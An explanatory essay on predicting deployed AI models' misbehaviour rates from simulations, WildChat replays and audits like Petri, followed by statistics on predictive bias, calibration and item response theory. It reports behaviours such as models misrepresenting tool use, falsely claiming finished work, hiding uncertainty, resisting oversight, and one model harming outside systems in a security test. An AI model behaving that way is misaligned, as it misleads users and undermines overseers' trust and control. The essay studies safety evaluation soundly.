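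A regulator forecasting the risk of a rival developer's model usually doesn't know the previous model's real rates either, so the fairer comparison is between the simulation and the challenging prompts. The team looked at 13 large changes in the rate of disallowed content across three successive releases. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts in seven (54%). Three of the prompts' six misses were for extremism, where every model had a failure rate of zero on the prompts, so they couldn't predict a rise or a fall. On the other ten changes, the simulation was right about nine and the prompts about seven. Over all 27 changes, large and small, the simulation was right about 20 and the prompts about 16.

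Zero failures on the test prompts could also make a forecast too low. GPT-5.4 failed 0.0% of the challenging prompts on non-violent wrongdoing, and the prediction line therefore gave a forecast of 0.7 cases per 100,000. The real rate was 16 times higher. Training a model on leaked test prompts could cause the same underestimate.

The simulation's forecasts were more accurate than those from the challenging prompts in six of the nine categories both covered (p = 0.047). This result is weaker than it sounds. The team froze its final forecasts only after GPT-5.4's release, though a day before anyone looked at the outcomes. The simulation was initially ahead in eight of the nine categories, but the researchers then corrected a mistake in the baseline, which made the baseline stronger. They no longer treat the result as confirmation of their hypothesis.

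The simulation under-predicted eight of the 11 kinds of disallowed content, over-predicted two and matched one to the first decimal place. This imbalance could be due to chance, especially as the categories are related. If it persisted in later releases, it would be a predictive bias that OpenAI could measure and correct. Outsiders could not tell whether other developers' models needed the same correction.

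### The 21-fold miss

Calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do a sum while behaving as though it had searched for information, first appeared in GPT-5.1. An automated audit of the replayed conversations would have found it before release, even though nobody had yet thought to test for it. But the simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000, down from 11.0 for GPT-5.2, and the real rate was 35.2. The forecast was 21 times too low and wrongly predicted a decrease.

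To find out why, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 itself, after release. Call the resulting rate *S*, the original forecast *F* and the real rate *R*. The error then splits into two factors:

$$\frac{R}{F} = \frac{R}{S} \times \frac{S}{F}.$$

The same model answers the same kind of conversation in *R* and *S*, so any difference between them comes from the environment, whether the replay software, the tools or some other feature of the real product that the simulation did not copy. Only the conversations differ between *S* and *F*, so *S/F* measures the effect of using GPT-5.2's conversations to forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour. If one factor is above 1 and the other is below, the errors partly cancel.

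The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of it, the worst error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, the environment alone must therefore account for a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that differed from ChatGPT's, and they have since changed it.

This is encouraging for OpenAI, which can fix its own software, but less so for someone testing a rival's model. The conversations mattered little here because GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-5.2 in the same product. A different company's chatbot may attract different users who want different things, and nobody has measured *S/F* for such a change. The environment would also be harder to copy, since an outsider may not know the rival's standing instructions or have its tools.

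The problem is worse for agents, because a single coding task can involve hundreds of commands, and letting an unreleased model run them on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. In a separate experiment on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's staff, the team used another model to simulate the tools' responses. At first, a judge asked to pick the real session out of a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. The team then gave the simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool calls and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to chance. Replaying GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 then gave rates of misbehaviour close to the real ones. But an outside evaluator would seldom have access to these four resources.

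### Later releases

OpenAI has kept using the method but has done little further checking of its forecasts against outcomes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in April, calls the method "still experimental" and warns of sometimes significant biases. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported a better simulation environment, in which replaying GPT-5.5's conversations reproduced its real rates with a median error of 1.2. However, the simulation had changed so much since April that OpenAI could not fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with what happened.

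The two reports also show how much a rate depends on how it is measured. In April, OpenAI forecast about 56 cases of harassment per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.5. In July, it forecast 8.6 for its new flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, but found no significant difference in harassment when it simulated both models the same way. Most of the apparent sixfold improvement must therefore come from changes in measurement. If one developer's figures can shift this much in three months, published rates from two developers with separate graders and policies are not comparable without a common procedure.

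OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a simulation built on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Both counts come from simulations, so they can't confirm that the real rate halved.

Even a perfect simulation would miss the rarest harms. OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure anything that happens less often than once in 200,000 messages. A good record on everyday failures is therefore no evidence about catastrophic ones for any developer's models.

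### A public substitute for private traffic

Outsiders can replay WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in place of ChatGPT's private conversations. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The resulting forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

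Two members of the team, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), extended the analysis to five models by adding o3 and GPT-5. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, they report a correlation of 0.65 between forecasts and real rates. Nineteen out of 20 forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. That is precise enough to tell a common failure from a very rare one, but a regulator would learn little from a forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 about whether a model meets a limit of 20. Within individual categories, the rank correlation between the models' WildChat rates and their real rates averaged 0.57.

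WildChat forecasts were much less accurate for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, including calculator hacking, lying about tools and claiming to have finished work. They report errors about 37 times larger for these than for the other 13. That figure is hard to interpret because the six make up most of the eight misalignment categories, for which the same post gives an average error of only 3.6. Since an error can't be smaller than a factor of 1, the two figures can't both be ordinary averages of the same errors. A few very large errors may have dominated one calculation but not the other. It is still plausible that the forecasts are worse for these six categories, because WildChat consists mostly of short chats. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

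Outside testers are also at a disadvantage because developers generally don't show them a model's full reasoning. Several of the categories depend on what the model was thinking, such as whether it knew that a fact was false, and OpenAI's grader could read the reasoning. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the grader, the average error on misalignment categories for their three models rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be chance. Sheahan and Carroll found a rise from 3.6 to 4.0 for their five models. The error rose far more for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled.

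The average loss of accuracy is small enough that an outsider could still learn something useful about dishonesty in chat. But these figures come from OpenAI models whose real rates the company already knew, running with the same safety systems as in ChatGPT. The loss could be larger or smaller on another developer's models.

### Fifteen models from four developers

In one test across developers, Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four laboratories, including OpenAI, through commercial APIs. Because laboratories disagree about what content to allow, the researchers dropped their list of categories and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to flag misaligned behaviour of any kind. They then ranked the models by how often their behaviour was flagged.

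They compared this ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating long artificial conversations designed to bring out serious misbehaviour, such as deception or resisting oversight. Eleven models appeared in both, although the researchers had to infer some of the names on the Petri chart from release dates. The rank correlation was 0.973, and 53 of the 55 pairs of models were in the same order in both rankings. The WildChat ranking hardly changed when an older OpenAI model was the grader. This is some reassurance, but OpenAI's graders could still share a bias.

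Such close agreement between everyday chats and staged emergencies is striking. It is tempting to conclude that both methods must be measuring how dangerous the models really are, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose that $r_{12}$ is the correlation between two tests, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are their correlations with real harm. Then

$$\left| r_2 - r_{12}\, r_1 \right| \le \sqrt{(1 - r_{12}^2)(1 - r_1^2)}.$$

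The two tests are so closely correlated ($r_{12}$ = 0.973) that their correlations with real harm must be similar. If the WildChat ranking were uncorrelated with real harm, Petri's correlation with harm would be between -0.23 and 0.23. If WildChat's correlation with harm were 0.9, Petri's would be between about 0.78 and 0.98. The agreement between the tests fits both cases equally well, so only data on outcomes can show which is true.

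Sheahan and Carroll are unsure how to explain it. WildChat may measure a general tendency to behave well that carries over to high-stakes situations. Or Petri's overall score may depend largely on ordinary faults, such as making things up or following instructions badly, in which case neither ranking is much evidence about rare and serious misbehaviour. Release date could also explain it, since both sets of scores follow a similar trend over time. The two tests might then agree only on which models are newer.

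A further reason for caution is that WildChat agreed much better with Petri, another test, than with real use, which both tests are supposed to predict. WildChat and Petri put 96% of model pairs in the same order, but WildChat predicted the better of two OpenAI models in real traffic only 63.9% of the time. The percentages are not strictly comparable, because the first comes from a single overall score, which is less noisy, and includes models that differ more from one another.

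We also can't tell from agreement between tests whether one prediction line fits every developer. In this invented example, two tests agree exactly on the scores of six models from two developers, expressed as forecasts per 100,000 conversations.

| Model | Forecast from either test | Real rate |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | 10 | 10 |
| Q1 | 15 | 45 |
| P2 | 20 | 20 |
| Q2 | 25 | 75 |
| P3 | 30 | 30 |
| Q3 | 35 | 105 |

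The tests agree perfectly, but their forecasts are perfectly accurate only for developer P. Every model from Q is three times as dangerous as forecast, and someone who could see only P's traffic would not know this. Q1 looks safer than P2 on the tests but is more than twice as harmful. OpenAI corresponds to P, and the last column has no real-traffic data for the other three laboratories.

WildChat may fit OpenAI best, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge. Its users chose to talk to ChatGPT models, and in the longer conversations a model must continue from replies that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote. Those replies may differ more from what another company's model would write, and that company's users may make requests that are rare in WildChat. A poor fit would make the forecasts less accurate, but not necessarily too low. They could be too high for a developer whose users are mostly programmers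 with harmless requests.

### Outcome data from other developers

OpenAI seems to be the only developer that has published forecasts of this kind alongside the rates it later measured, though others may make the same comparison privately. Anthropic has published some similar work, but without the later rates. For example, the system card for Claude Mythos Preview scores several models on how closely they follow Anthropic's written principles, using about 1,000 conversations for each model. Anthropic cautions that these conversations are synthetic and may not reflect real use.

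Anthropic also simulated a real incident in which Claude Mythos 5 took harmful actions on outside systems during a cybersecurity test, and ran two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, through the simulation. Both took harmful actions much less often, and only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result means for the real world. There is no measured real-world rate to compare it with, because one incident with an older model can't provide one.

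Anthropic also describes, on its alignment research blog, how an audit can favour some models over others. Its researchers searched for scenarios that produced interesting failures, and often adjusted the details to suit the models they were working with. A different model might show a lower failure rate only because nobody had found the version of the scenario that would make it fail. If so, a test developed on one company's models would underpredict failures in other companies' models.

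Williams and colleagues ask other laboratories to measure how well public conversations predict the behaviour of their own models. In a forum post about the work, they argue that safety evaluations should be "forecasts with post-release scorecards". Li and colleagues also want public benchmarks to be tied more closely to real use, and academic researchers and companies to communicate better.

A developer could answer the request without publishing any private conversations. It would need to replay the same WildChat sample with several of its models, grade the replies and its own traffic by a shared set of rules, and publish the two rates for each model. Three or four releases from a second developer would be enough to draw a rough prediction line beside OpenAI's.

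## Comparing prediction lines between families

Two developers' prediction lines would never match exactly, so an analyst needs to tell whether a difference is real or due to chance, and at which scores it matters. Researchers who study employment and admission tests do this with a single regression, a method that goes back to Cleary. Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce (2010) describe the procedure in *Revival of Test Bias Research in Preemployment Testing* and argue that it can mislead.

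### One regression for two families

Let *x* be the logarithm (to base 10) of a model's test rate and *y* the logarithm of its real rate, with both rates per 100,000. Let *g* be 0 for a model from the reference family and 1 for a model from the other family. The regression is

$$y = a + bx + cg + d(x \times g) + e,$$

where *e* is whatever the lines leave unexplained. For the reference family *g* is 0, so its line is *a* + *bx*. The other family's line is (*a* + *c*) + (*b* + *d*)*x*. The coefficient *c* is therefore the difference between the two intercepts, and *d* is the difference between the two slopes. If both are zero, one line serves both families.

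In this invented example, the reference line is *y* = 0.2 + *x*. Family B follows *y* = 0.8 + *x*, so *c* is 0.6 and *d* is zero. Family C follows *y* = 0.2 + 0.5*x*, so *c* is zero and *d* is −0.5.

| Test rate | Forecast from the reference line | Real rate in family B | Real rate in family C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 16 | 63 | 5 |
| 100 | 158 | 631 | 16 |

Family B's models are four times as harmful as forecast at every score, because adding 0.6 to the base-10 logarithm of a rate multiplies the rate by four. For family C, the error grows with the score. The forecast is right at a test rate of 1, three times too high at 10 and ten times too high at 100. An analyst who had outcomes only for C's safest models would not detect this error.

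The value of *c* also depends on which test rate corresponds to *x* = 0, because *c* is the gap between the lines at that point. Here that rate is 1. If the analyst set *x* to zero at a test rate of 100 instead, *c* for family C would change from 0 to −1, although neither line had moved. Saying only that two families "differ in intercept" is therefore not very informative when their slopes also differ. Reporting the gap at a score that matters, such as a regulator's limit, is more useful.

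Correlations, which can't reveal a difference in intercept, can hide a difference in slope too. Within a family, the correlation is

$$r_{xy} = \text{slope} \times \frac{\text{spread of } x}{\text{spread of } y}.$$

Family C's slope is half the reference family's, so its real rates vary half as much over the same range of test rates. Both families still have a correlation of 1.0, because every model lies exactly on its family's line. In *Differential Prediction Generalization in College Admissions Testing* (2016), Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce cite the testing profession's joint standards, according to which correlations are inadequate evidence about differential prediction when groups differ in their averages or spreads.

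### The order of testing

The usual procedure compares three versions of the regression:

1. The analyst fits one common line, then the full regression with *c* and *d*. If the full version does not fit better than chance would explain, there is no evidence of predictive bias and the analysis stops.
2. If it does fit better, the analyst drops *d*, which forces the lines to be parallel. A clearly worse fit means that the slopes differ.
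3. If the slopes do not differ, the analyst compares the parallel lines with the common line. A clearly better fit for the parallel lines means that the intercepts differ.

Slopes are compared before intercepts because, if the slopes differ, the gap between the lines changes with the score. Every family after the first needs its own *c* and *d*. A comparison of eight developers would therefore require 16 coefficients, nearly as many as the 18 models in the main comparison by Wang and colleagues. A slope also can't be estimated for a developer with only one model.

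Another approach is to find the version that best predicts cases not used to fit it. Aguinis and Culpepper recommend this and use the Akaike information criterion (AIC) as a shortcut. The AIC measures how badly a version fits and adds two points for every quantity it estimates, so the version with the lowest AIC should predict new cases best.

The regression that matches the true slopes isn't always the best at predicting new cases. In one simulation, the reference slope was 0.5 and the other group's slope was lower by 0.069. With 1,000 simulated people, a regression that assumed parallel lines predicted new cases slightly better than the full regression, which let the slopes differ. The full regression did better only with 5,000 people. When data are scarce, the error in estimating an extra coefficient can outweigh the benefit of including it.

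Sawyer found the same thing with real students in *Using Demographic Information in Predicting College Freshman Grades*, a report for the testing organisation ACT. More often than not, separate equations for racial and ethnic groups predicted new students' grades less accurately than one equation for everyone. Three releases from a rival developer provide far less data than any college has, so fitting a separate line to them could easily make the forecasts worse.

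### Differences that do not come from a flaw in the test

Two families can have different prediction lines even if a model's real rate depends only on its underlying tendency to misbehave, and in the same way in every family. This can happen because the test measures that tendency with some error. It contains only a sample of the possible items, and its graders make mistakes.

Reliability, written *r*, is the share of the variation in a family's scores that comes from real differences between its models. If *r* is 0.7, the other 30% is error. A model that scores far above its family's average has probably had some bad luck, and one that scores far below has probably had some good luck. The best estimate of its tendency therefore lies between its own score *x* and the family average μ:

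$$\text{estimate} = r x + (1 - r)\mu.$$

Two models with the same score but different family averages have different estimates. Let β be the slope of the real rate on the underlying tendency, and suppose that β and *r* are the same in both families. Then their lines are parallel, and the gap between them is

$$c = \beta (1 - r)(\mu_{\text{other}} - \mu_{\text{reference}}).$$

Suppose β is 1, *r* is 0.7, and the average test rates are 100 in the reference family and 1,000 in the other, a gap of one log unit. A model from the reference family with a test rate of 316, halfway between the averages on a log scale, has done worse than usual for its family, so the best estimate of its underlying rate is 224. A model from the other family with the same test rate has done better than usual, and its estimate is 447. The gap *c* between the estimates is 0.3 log units, or a factor of two. The reference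 line would therefore under-predict by a factor of two for the riskier family, and over-predict by the same factor for a family one log unit safer than the reference.

A regulator who ignored these errors would misjudge both families. But the items work the same way in every family, so looking for an unfair item would waste time. The remedy is better measurement, and raising reliability to 0.95 would shrink the error from a factor of two to about 12%.

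Safety scores probably contain a lot of this kind of error. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) cites evidence that the order of responses, the grader's instructions and the choice of grading model can substantially change the results. In its own comparison, the safest and least safe models kept their ranks across set-ups, but fine-tuned models changed rank a great deal. Running the same prompts many times averages out the randomness in a model's replies but can't remove errors from the choice of prompts or grader.

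Measurement error can also make slopes differ, because the slope on the observed score is β*r*, where *r* is the score's reliability. If fine-tuned models have less reliable scores, a family made up of them will have a flatter line. Reliability also depends on how much a family's models differ from one another. Suppose the error variance is 0.03 in two families, but the variance of the models' true tendencies is 0.07 in the first and 0.01 in the second. Reliability is then 0.7 in the first family and 0.25 in the second, and if β is 1, the slopes are also 0.7 and 0.25. The test is equally precise in both families, and seems to predict poorly in the second only because that family's models are nearly alike.

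Omitted variables can have similar effects. An omitted variable is anything that affects the real rate but is missing from the regression. Say that developer Q runs a filter that blocks three-quarters of its models' harmful replies, and the analyst tests the models without it. Q's real rates will be a quarter of the forecast, so *c* is −0.6. If Q also tightens the filter for models that test badly, its real rates will rise more slowly than its test rates, and its line will be flatter, like family C's. Aguinis and Culpepper describe a similar problem in colleges, where extra tutoring and counselling for some groups can change the relation between test scores and grades. Combining the causes, the slope in any one group is

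$$b = \beta r + \nu,$$

where ν is the contribution of omitted variables that vary along with the underlying tendency. A difference in slope can come from any of the three terms, and the regression alone can't tell the analyst which.

A narrow range of scores can also mislead. If family C's models all have test rates between 50 and 200, their real rates are between 7 and 14 times lower than forecast. With a little scatter, this pattern is hard to distinguish from a line parallel to the reference line and ten times lower. An analyst who therefore divided all of C's forecasts by ten would predict a real rate of 0.16 per 100,000 for a later model with a test rate of 1, when the real rate would be 1.6. Aguinis and colleagues point out that differences in slope can be mistaken for differences in intercept in the same way when a study covers only applicants above a cut-off.

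A narrow range of test rates lowers the correlation but does not necessarily distort the line. Aguinis and colleagues explain in the 2016 paper that the regression coefficients stay correct if the relationship is linear and the missing outcomes depend only on scores included in the regression. The estimates do become less certain, and if the spread of test rates halves, the analyst needs four times as many models to estimate the slope with the same precision.

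The condition about missing outcomes could easily fail for AI, because only released models have real rates. Holding back models purely for their scores on this test doesn't distort the line. But a developer may also hold back a model because it did badly on the developer's private tests. The high-scoring models it releases will then be unusually safe for their scores, and its line will look flatter than if it had released everything. A stricter developer would therefore have a flatter line than a laxer one, even if the two built identical models.

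### When the score becomes pass or fail

A regulator may only need to decide whether to flag a model for further review, without forecasting the rate. Comparing how many risky models the test misses in each family can give a very different impression from comparing prediction lines, even though it seems the natural comparison for this decision. Here are two invented families of 100 models each.

| | First family | Second family |
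|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50, of which 30 are risky | 10, of which 6 are risky |
| Not flagged | 50, of which 5 are risky | 90, of which 9 are risky |
| Share of flagged models that are risky | 60% | 60% |
| Share of unflagged models that are risky | 10% | 10% |
| Share of risky models that the test misses | 14% | 60% |
| Share of safe models that the test flags | 31% | 5% |

The result means the same thing in both families, since a flagged model has a 60% chance of being risky and an unflagged one has a 10% chance. Yet the test misses 5 of the 35 risky models in the first family and 9 of the 15 in the second. The second developer's critics could object that the test misses most of its risky models, and the first developer could object that the test flags its safe models six times as often as its rival's. These differences in error rates are real, but they don't show predictive bias.

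The same argument broke out over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their White counterparts to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, which developed the tool, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained how both could be right. Let *p* be the share of a group that is truly risky, PPV the share of flagged cases that are risky, FNR the share of risky cases that the test misses, and FPR the share of safe cases that it flags. Then

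$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot (1-\text{FNR}).$$

If PPV is the same in two groups but the share of risky cases (*p*) differs, the groups can't have both the same false positive rate (FPR) and the same false negative rate (FNR). This follows from the definitions, so it holds for any test. In the COMPAS data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended, so the error rates had to differ at any cut-off where a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) gives two exceptions, which are when the groups have equal shares of risky cases and when the test never flags a safe case.

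Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that express a probability. They considered three conditions, given here for models instead of defendants:

- Calibration: in each family, about 60% of the models with a score of 60% are risky, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for risky models: the average score of risky models is the same in each family.
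- Balance for safe models: the average score of safe models is the same in each family.

All three can hold at once only if the scores predict perfectly or the families contain the same share of risky models. Even satisfying them approximately requires data close to one of those two cases. In the invented example, suppose each flagged model scores 60% and each unflagged model scores 10%. These scores are calibrated, but the risky models' scores average 53% in the first family and 30% in the second.

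Of the three, calibration is closest to Cleary's idea of an unbiased test. Chouldechova notes that researchers on educational testing describe a well-calibrated instrument as free from predictive bias. Calibration is also the condition a regulator needs when deciding about a single model, because the regulator knows the model's score and wants to know its risk. The miss rate is calculated over the models that are truly risky, which nobody can identify in advance.

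Forcing the miss rates to match would make the test much less useful. To bring the second family's miss rate down to about 14%, the regulator would have to catch seven more of its risky models. One in ten of the 90 unflagged models is risky, so without further information the only way is to flag 70 of them at random. The regulator would then have flagged 80 models, 13 of them risky, and a flag would mean a 16% chance of risk in that family and 60% in the other. However, the earlier, 2016 version of Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* defends balancing error rates for some uses, while accepting that this usually introduces predictive bias. Her concern was penalties that fall more heavily on people who would not have reoffended, and the nearest equivalent for AI is a developer paying for reviews of safe models.

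Miss rates matter for deciding how strict a test should be. If nine risky models in 90 is too many, the regulator can lower the threshold for all models. Chouldechova cites estimates that in criminal justice a missed reoffender costs between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much as a false alarm. The ratio could be far higher for AI, where a missed model could cause a catastrophe.

Even a calibrated score can give unequal results at a threshold. If one family's flagged models barely exceed the threshold and another's exceed it tenfold, a larger share of the second group will be risky, even though both families follow the same prediction line. An analyst who has the full scores should therefore compare prediction lines before comparing pass rates.

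### What studies of people found

By 2010 psychologists largely agreed that slopes rarely differed between ethnic groups, and that when a shared line was wrong, it usually over-predicted the performance of minority groups. Most of the evidence was American, but studies in the Netherlands, Israel and South Africa had similar results. Aguinis and colleagues challenged this consensus in their 2010 paper.

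They argued partly from statistical power, the chance that a study will detect a difference that exists. The typical study of a job test had only about 70 to 110 people. One much larger study, by Rotundo and Sackett in 1999, compared 17,020 White workers with 1,212 Black workers and found no difference in slope. The correlations between test scores and supervisors' ratings were 0.15 and 0.10. Aguinis and colleagues calculated that the study had only a 10% chance of detecting a difference of that size. In a second comparison, with 6,296 Black workers, the chance was 5.1%, barely above the 5% false alarm rate. The second figure is weaker evidence against the study, because the correlations in that comparison differed by only 0.01, which even a study of 170,000 people would almost certainly have missed.

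The smaller group limits statistical power, however large the other group is. Suppose an analyst has three models from OpenAI and three from a rival, with similar scatter in both groups. Adding more OpenAI models would reduce the uncertainty in the average gap between the groups by at most about 29%, because the rival would still have only three.

The other part of the argument was that measurement error alone would make a shared line over-predict for minority groups, because they had lower average scores in the college and job tests at issue. With a reliability of 0.8 and a gap of one standard deviation between the groups, a study of 250 people would wrongly report a difference in intercepts 11.7% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. With 1,500 people, it would do so 45.8% of the time. Larger studies make this mistake more often because more data make the bias from measurement error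 easier to detect without reducing it.

Aguinis and colleagues also ran simulations under about 3.2 million combinations of conditions. When slopes differed, the regression detected the difference 56% of the time on average, and the typical estimate of its effect was less than a sixth of the true size. When intercepts did not differ, the regression falsely detected a difference 9% of the time. These averages depend on which conditions they simulated. The old consensus could have been an artefact, but the simulations do not establish that it was.

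Mattern and Patterson (2013), in *Test of Slope and Intercept Bias in College Admissions*, replied with data on more than 475,000 students, enough to detect small differences. Differences in slope explained between 0.1% and 1.3% of the variation in first-year grades, and differences in intercept explained between 0.4% and 3.2%, depending on the groups compared and the corrections applied. The shared line over-predicted the grades of Black and Hispanic students and under-predicted those of women. Berry and Zhao (2015), in *Addressing Criticisms of Existing Predictive Bias Research*, considered the criticisms and still concluded that cognitive tests over-predict the job performance of African Americans.

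These replies make it unlikely that large differences in slope had gone unnoticed in college admissions. But a difference that explains little of the overall variation can still produce a sizable error for the group concerned. If a tenth of all students earn grades 0.3 standard deviations below the line, that gap explains less than 1% of the variation because the group is small. Predictions from a safety evaluation could likewise be several times too low for one minor developer's models, even if the evaluation explains nearly all the variation between models. Analysts should report the size of the error for each family as well as the improvement in overall fit.

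Aguinis and Culpepper reanalyzed the college data in 2024, using AIC to compare the three versions of the regression. The full version, with different slopes and intercepts, had the best AIC in all 247 college cohorts for Black and White students and in all 264 for Latino and White students. This is hard to reconcile with the small effects that Mattern and Patterson found in the same data, especially as a cohort could include as few as 15 students from one of the groups. Even if the result is right, a better AIC shows only that including a difference between groups improves prediction, and that difference could still be small.

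The dispute over Hispanic job applicants began with a 2020 analysis by Berry and others, which combined 305 samples, with 9,917 Hispanic and 74,428 White people, and found that tests would under-predict Hispanic performance much of the time. In *Challenging Conclusions About Predictive Bias Against Hispanic Test Takers in Personnel Selection* (2021), Sackett, Zhang and Berry used 119 studies of a government test battery and reached the opposite conclusion, though they said it depended on the corrections. They attributed the disagreement to differences in the samples, the estimate of validity and the correction for restricted range. Researchers then debated whether studies of existing employees, whom employers have already selected, need that correction at all. Anyone comparing AI developers will also have to decide whether to correct for restricted range, since the developers' released models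 are also a selected group.

Sawyer found that changes over time in colleges' average grades biased his predictions much more than differences between demographic groups did, which suggests that the focus on groups may be partly misplaced. Bias from any source was also usually much smaller than the ordinary scatter of individual students around the prediction line. AI models' rates also drift while the models are in service, so an analyst who compares one developer's outcomes from spring with another's from autumn could easily mistake a change over time for a difference between families.

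### Lines fitted to AI model families

No second developer has published outcomes, so the closest AI equivalents of this regression predict other things. *Target-Independent Micro-Interventions for Predicting Training Response Across Language-Model Families* (2026) uses the effects of small trial interventions to predict how models from five families will respond to training. On held-out training runs, the typical error was 0.824 with one relation for all families. Giving each family its own intercept reduced it to 0.802, and adding separate slopes reduced it to 0.750. The full version's squared error was 17.3% lower than the shared version's, and most of that reduction came from the slopes. If safety scores behaved in the same way, multiplying a rival's forecasts by a constant would correct only a small part of the error.

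The gain also varied with the subject of the training, from 48% for science and 18.8% for code to 1.8% for reading and 0.3% for mathematics. For mathematics, separate intercepts without separate slopes made the predictions worse. So a family might need its own line for one kind of harm and not for another. With only five families, though, these figures are weak evidence about others. The versions with separate lines also used results from every family, so they could not have produced a forecast for a new one.

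*Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) selects a few benchmarks and uses a model's scores on them to predict its scores on the rest. It then repeats this with a whole model family left out, which is closer to an outsider's position. In most of the datasets, the predictions were worse for the missing family than for ordinary held-out models, and they were much worse for some families than others. On a collection of tests for models that turn text into numerical representations, the accuracy measure was 0.868 for one developer's models and 0.318 for another's.

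The statistical method matters too. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) predicts a model's full benchmark score from a tenth of the items. When it left out whole families, including Qwen's and Llama's, the typical error for those families was 1.9 with the best method and 5.4 with the worst. A poor prediction for a new family may therefore be partly due to the method used.

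Both studies predict test scores from other test scores, which should be easier than predicting harm in real use. Leaving a family out of the fitting data may also reduce accuracy more than the results show. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* identified families by the models' names, so on one well-known knowledge test, some fine-tuned versions of the excluded family stayed in the fitting data because their names didn't reveal the family.

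## Testing whether the items work the same way in every family

Most developers publish no outcomes, so outsiders can't estimate their prediction lines. But some public leaderboards show how each model responded to every item, which allows a narrower test. The analyst matches models from two families by how safe they seem overall, then checks whether the matched models are equally likely to respond safely to each item. If they aren't, the same score may mean different things in the two families, which would affect any forecast based on it.

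### A trait for each model and a difficulty for each item

"Equally safe overall" needs a definition that doesn't depend on any single item. Item response theory (IRT) assumes that each model has an underlying trait, such as a tendency to refuse harmful requests, which its responses reflect imperfectly. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, use the two-parameter version, in which the probability that a model passes an item is

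$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}.$$

Here θ is the model's trait, *b* is the item's difficulty, and *a* is its discrimination, which is how sharply the item separates models just above its difficulty from models just below. A pass is a safe response, so a higher θ means a safer model, the reverse of the risk scores used for prediction lines. If an item has a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 1, a model with θ = 1 passes half the time, a model with θ = 2 passes 73% of the time, and a model with θ = 0 passes 27% of the time. If the discrimination were 3, the last two figures would be 95% and 5%. Software estimates all the traits, difficulties and discriminations together from a table of which models passed which items, without using any data on outcomes.

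Measurement invariance means that the same formula, with the same *a* and *b*, holds in every family. Olivera Aguilar (2010), in *A Study of Statistical Power and Type I Errors*, gives the general definition, which for models becomes

$$P(\text{response} \mid \theta, \text{family}) = P(\text{response} \mid \theta).$$

One family can still be safer than another, but only because its models have higher values of θ. An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when it fails this condition. In uniform DIF, the item is harder for one family at every level of the trait. In non-uniform DIF, the item's discrimination differs between families, so it may favour one family among safer models and the other among riskier ones.

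A gap in pass rates is not enough to show DIF. In the tutorial *Differential Item Functioning*, Briggs analyzes a mathematics test taken by 755 female and 745 male students. On one item the male students did better by 7.6 percentage points, but the difference was negligible among students with similar total scores. On another, the female students did better by only 3.1 points, but this item was more suspicious because their total scores were lower on average, so they should have done slightly worse on it. Briggs also notes that DIF doesn't prove an item unfair, since the item may depend on a second trait that the test ought to measure.

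### Matching models before comparing them

The Mantel-Haenszel procedure is the most widely used way to find DIF without fitting an IRT model, although analysts can also use it with IRT estimates of the trait. They sort the AI models into bands by estimated trait or total score, compare the families within each band, and pool the comparisons. This invented example has one item and 40 AI models.

| Band | First family | Second family | Odds ratio |
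|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 8 of 10 pass | 4 of 10 pass | 6.0 |
| Upper | 9 of 10 pass | 7 of 10 pass | 3.9 |

In the lower band the odds of passing are 8 to 2 for the first family and 4 to 6 for the second, and the first odds are six times the second. To pool the bands, let *A* and *B* be the first family's passes and failures in a band, *C* and *D* the second family's, and *N* the number of models in the band. The common odds ratio is

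$$\hat\alpha = \frac{\sum AD/N}{\sum BC/N} = \frac{(8 \times 6)/20 + (9 \times 3)/20}{(2 \times 4)/20 + (1 \times 7)/20} = \frac{3.75}{0.75} = 5.$$

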